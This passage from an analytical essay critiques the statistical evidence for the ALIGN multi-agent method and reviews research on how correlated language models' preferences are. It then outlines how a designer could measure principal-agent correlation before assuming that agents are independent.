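ALIGN beats the best baseline in every row, but mostly by narrow margins, and Zhu and colleagues report no standard errors. On GSM8K, which has about 1,300 test questions, the standard error of ALIGN's score is about 1.3 percentage points, and its lead is 1.5 points. The comparison with voting is also uneven, because ALIGN's three agents made about 275 model calls per question on GSM8K and generated about 490,000 tokens, whereas the vote used 16 samples. The comparison with rStar is more informative because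 rStar also starts from the agents' submissions. ALIGN beats it by 1.8 points on MATH, 7.2 on GSM8K and 1.8 on GSM-Hard.

Competition accounts for little of the improvement over a typical agent. In the first three rows, the game raised the agents' average accuracy by 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3 points. The principal's choice among their answers then added 3.9, 6.3 and 2.1 points. With three copies of Mistral, which differed only through random sampling, choosing added just 1.3 points. Copies probably share more of their mistakes, which leaves the principal less to choose from.

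The choice of principal seems to matter more than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They repeated the experiment with Llama 2 as the principal, on 300 questions per benchmark, and concluded that ALIGN is robust to this change. ALIGN still beat rStar, but in all three of these tests the best agent was more accurate before the game than the whole system was afterwards. The gaps are within the margin of error, and picking the best agent in hindsight slightly overstates its accuracy. Even so, the tests provide no evidence that a principal would do better with these three agents than with only the best one.

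The paper is also unclear about which model was the principal in the main experiment. One passage names Qwen2.5-7B and another names a Llama 2 model, but the paper describes the Llama 2 model as the replacement used in the robustness test.

All the agents date from 2023 or 2024, and stronger models could raise or lower the correlations. Self-consistency becomes a better guide to quality as a model's most common answer becomes correct more often. But the studies of correlated errors found that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes, so a strong principal and strong agents might agree more both because they are right more often and because their mistakes are more alike.

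### How alike models' preferences are

In ALIGN's theory, every agent has the same utility function, but the experiments don't measure whether agents value the same answers. Each agent's utility depends on its own samples, so an answer that one model produces often may have no utility for another. Other researchers have measured whether different models have similar preferences, though over different things.

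In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They used choices among 500 outcomes to estimate each model's utility for every outcome. They compared the models' utilities by cosine similarity, which equals the ordinary correlation when each model's utilities average zero. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more similar utilities.

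They suggest that the models converge because developers train them on overlapping data, but they didn't test this explanation. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) offers some indirect support. Models that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text already tended to write the same few metaphors, especially when the prompt cast them as assistants. This suggests that their candidates converge early, and their preferences might too.

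Two models' utilities can be highly correlated over a wide range of outcomes even when the models disagree about similar outcomes. Suppose 90% of the variation in each model's utilities is between categories, such as saving lives and owing money, and the models agree completely about the categories. The other 10% is within categories, where their preferences are unrelated. Their overall correlation is 0.9, but their correlation within any category is zero. Agents who propose answers to the same question choose among similar options, so the correlation within a category is more relevant to delegation.

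In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A model's rankings in two different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96 across all 50 outcomes, but only 0.88 across those that involved human lives. On the outcomes involving human lives, the correlation was 0.42 for one model's least similar pair of contexts. Two copies of one model may therefore disagree if their prompts describe different tasks.

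Other critics question whether a single utility function describes a model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that no single utility function, however noisy, could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. Each model behaved as if it had several rankings, and two models could agree on average while their separate rankings disagreed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work from models by offering outcomes the models had said they preferred, but the quality of the work didn't improve. A preference that appears in a forced choice may therefore have no effect on what an agent proposes.

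The experiments in which models had to begin the tasks they chose partly avoid this objection. Wang and colleagues confirmed that more capable models have stronger and more consistent preferences, although the evidence for consistency was weaker on occupational tasks. Their results on similarity were mixed. The median correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for broad categories of question and 0.63 for individual questions. For occupational tasks, it was 0.53 for industry sectors and 0.46 for individual tasks, and some pairs were near zero. Models' preferences were closer to those of other models with similar capability. Chance variation lowers correlations for individual items, so measurement error may explain part of the drop from categories to items.

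Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found much less agreement. They asked nine open-weight models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. Llama models of different sizes gave the same five most likely airports in fewer than 13% of cases. This measure is strict, since one different airport counts as a disagreement, and the models were predicting someone else's choices. Still, the result shows that models from one family can differ considerably.

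Studies of how models score or compare work come closer to what a principal and her agents do. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored texts on several qualities, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for specificity. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), models that judged pairs of responses agreed 78% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed least when the two responses came from Qwen models of different sizes, and those responses were probably the hardest to tell apart.

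The setting most like the grant example is *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), where eight models chose between directions for future research. Pairs of models agreed on 62% of comparisons on average, and individual pairs ranged from 51% to 80%. All three pairs from the same company agreed more often than average. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that models' biases on matters of opinion tend to be more correlated within a family than between families.

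These figures show that the agent-agent correlation depends on what the models are judging, how close the options are and whether the models come from the same family, so no single value fits every case. The correlation matters mainly when agents have outcome payoffs.

### What to measure before assuming independence

A designer can test the assumption on a few hundred tasks whose answers are known or that people have graded. She should use the same prompts as in the finished system, because preferences can change with context. For each task, she collects all the agents' candidates and has the principal and every agent score each one, including those that other agents found. If the agents' payoffs come from a formula, as in ALIGN, she should use the formula's values instead of asking the models what they prefer.

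She can use these scores to estimate the principal-agent correlation within each task. A correlation near zero doesn't establish independence, so she should also check how an agent's scores vary among the candidates that are best for the principal. To detect a true correlation of 0.2 with 80% probability, she needs about 190 independent pairs of scores. Several candidates from one task give less information than the same number from different tasks.

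She should then compare both sets of scores with the known answers. If the principal and the agents agree more than quality can explain, the excess comes from shared mistakes or tastes. In that case a different principal might help more than another agent. To find out whether the agents share a bias, she can put quality and each agent's scores on the same scale, subtract quality from the scores, and correlate what is left. For the candidate correlation, she needs to record which agents fail on which tasks.

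The principal can also measure the gain from several agents directly. In one setup, a single agent receives the whole pool of candidates and makes one proposal. In the other, several agents divide the same pool and make one proposal each, and the principal chooses among the proposals. The difference between the two outcomes, scored against the known answers, is the gain from dividing the search among these models. She should also include the best single agent, selected on separate questions, because ALIGN with Llama 2 as principal never did better than its best agent.
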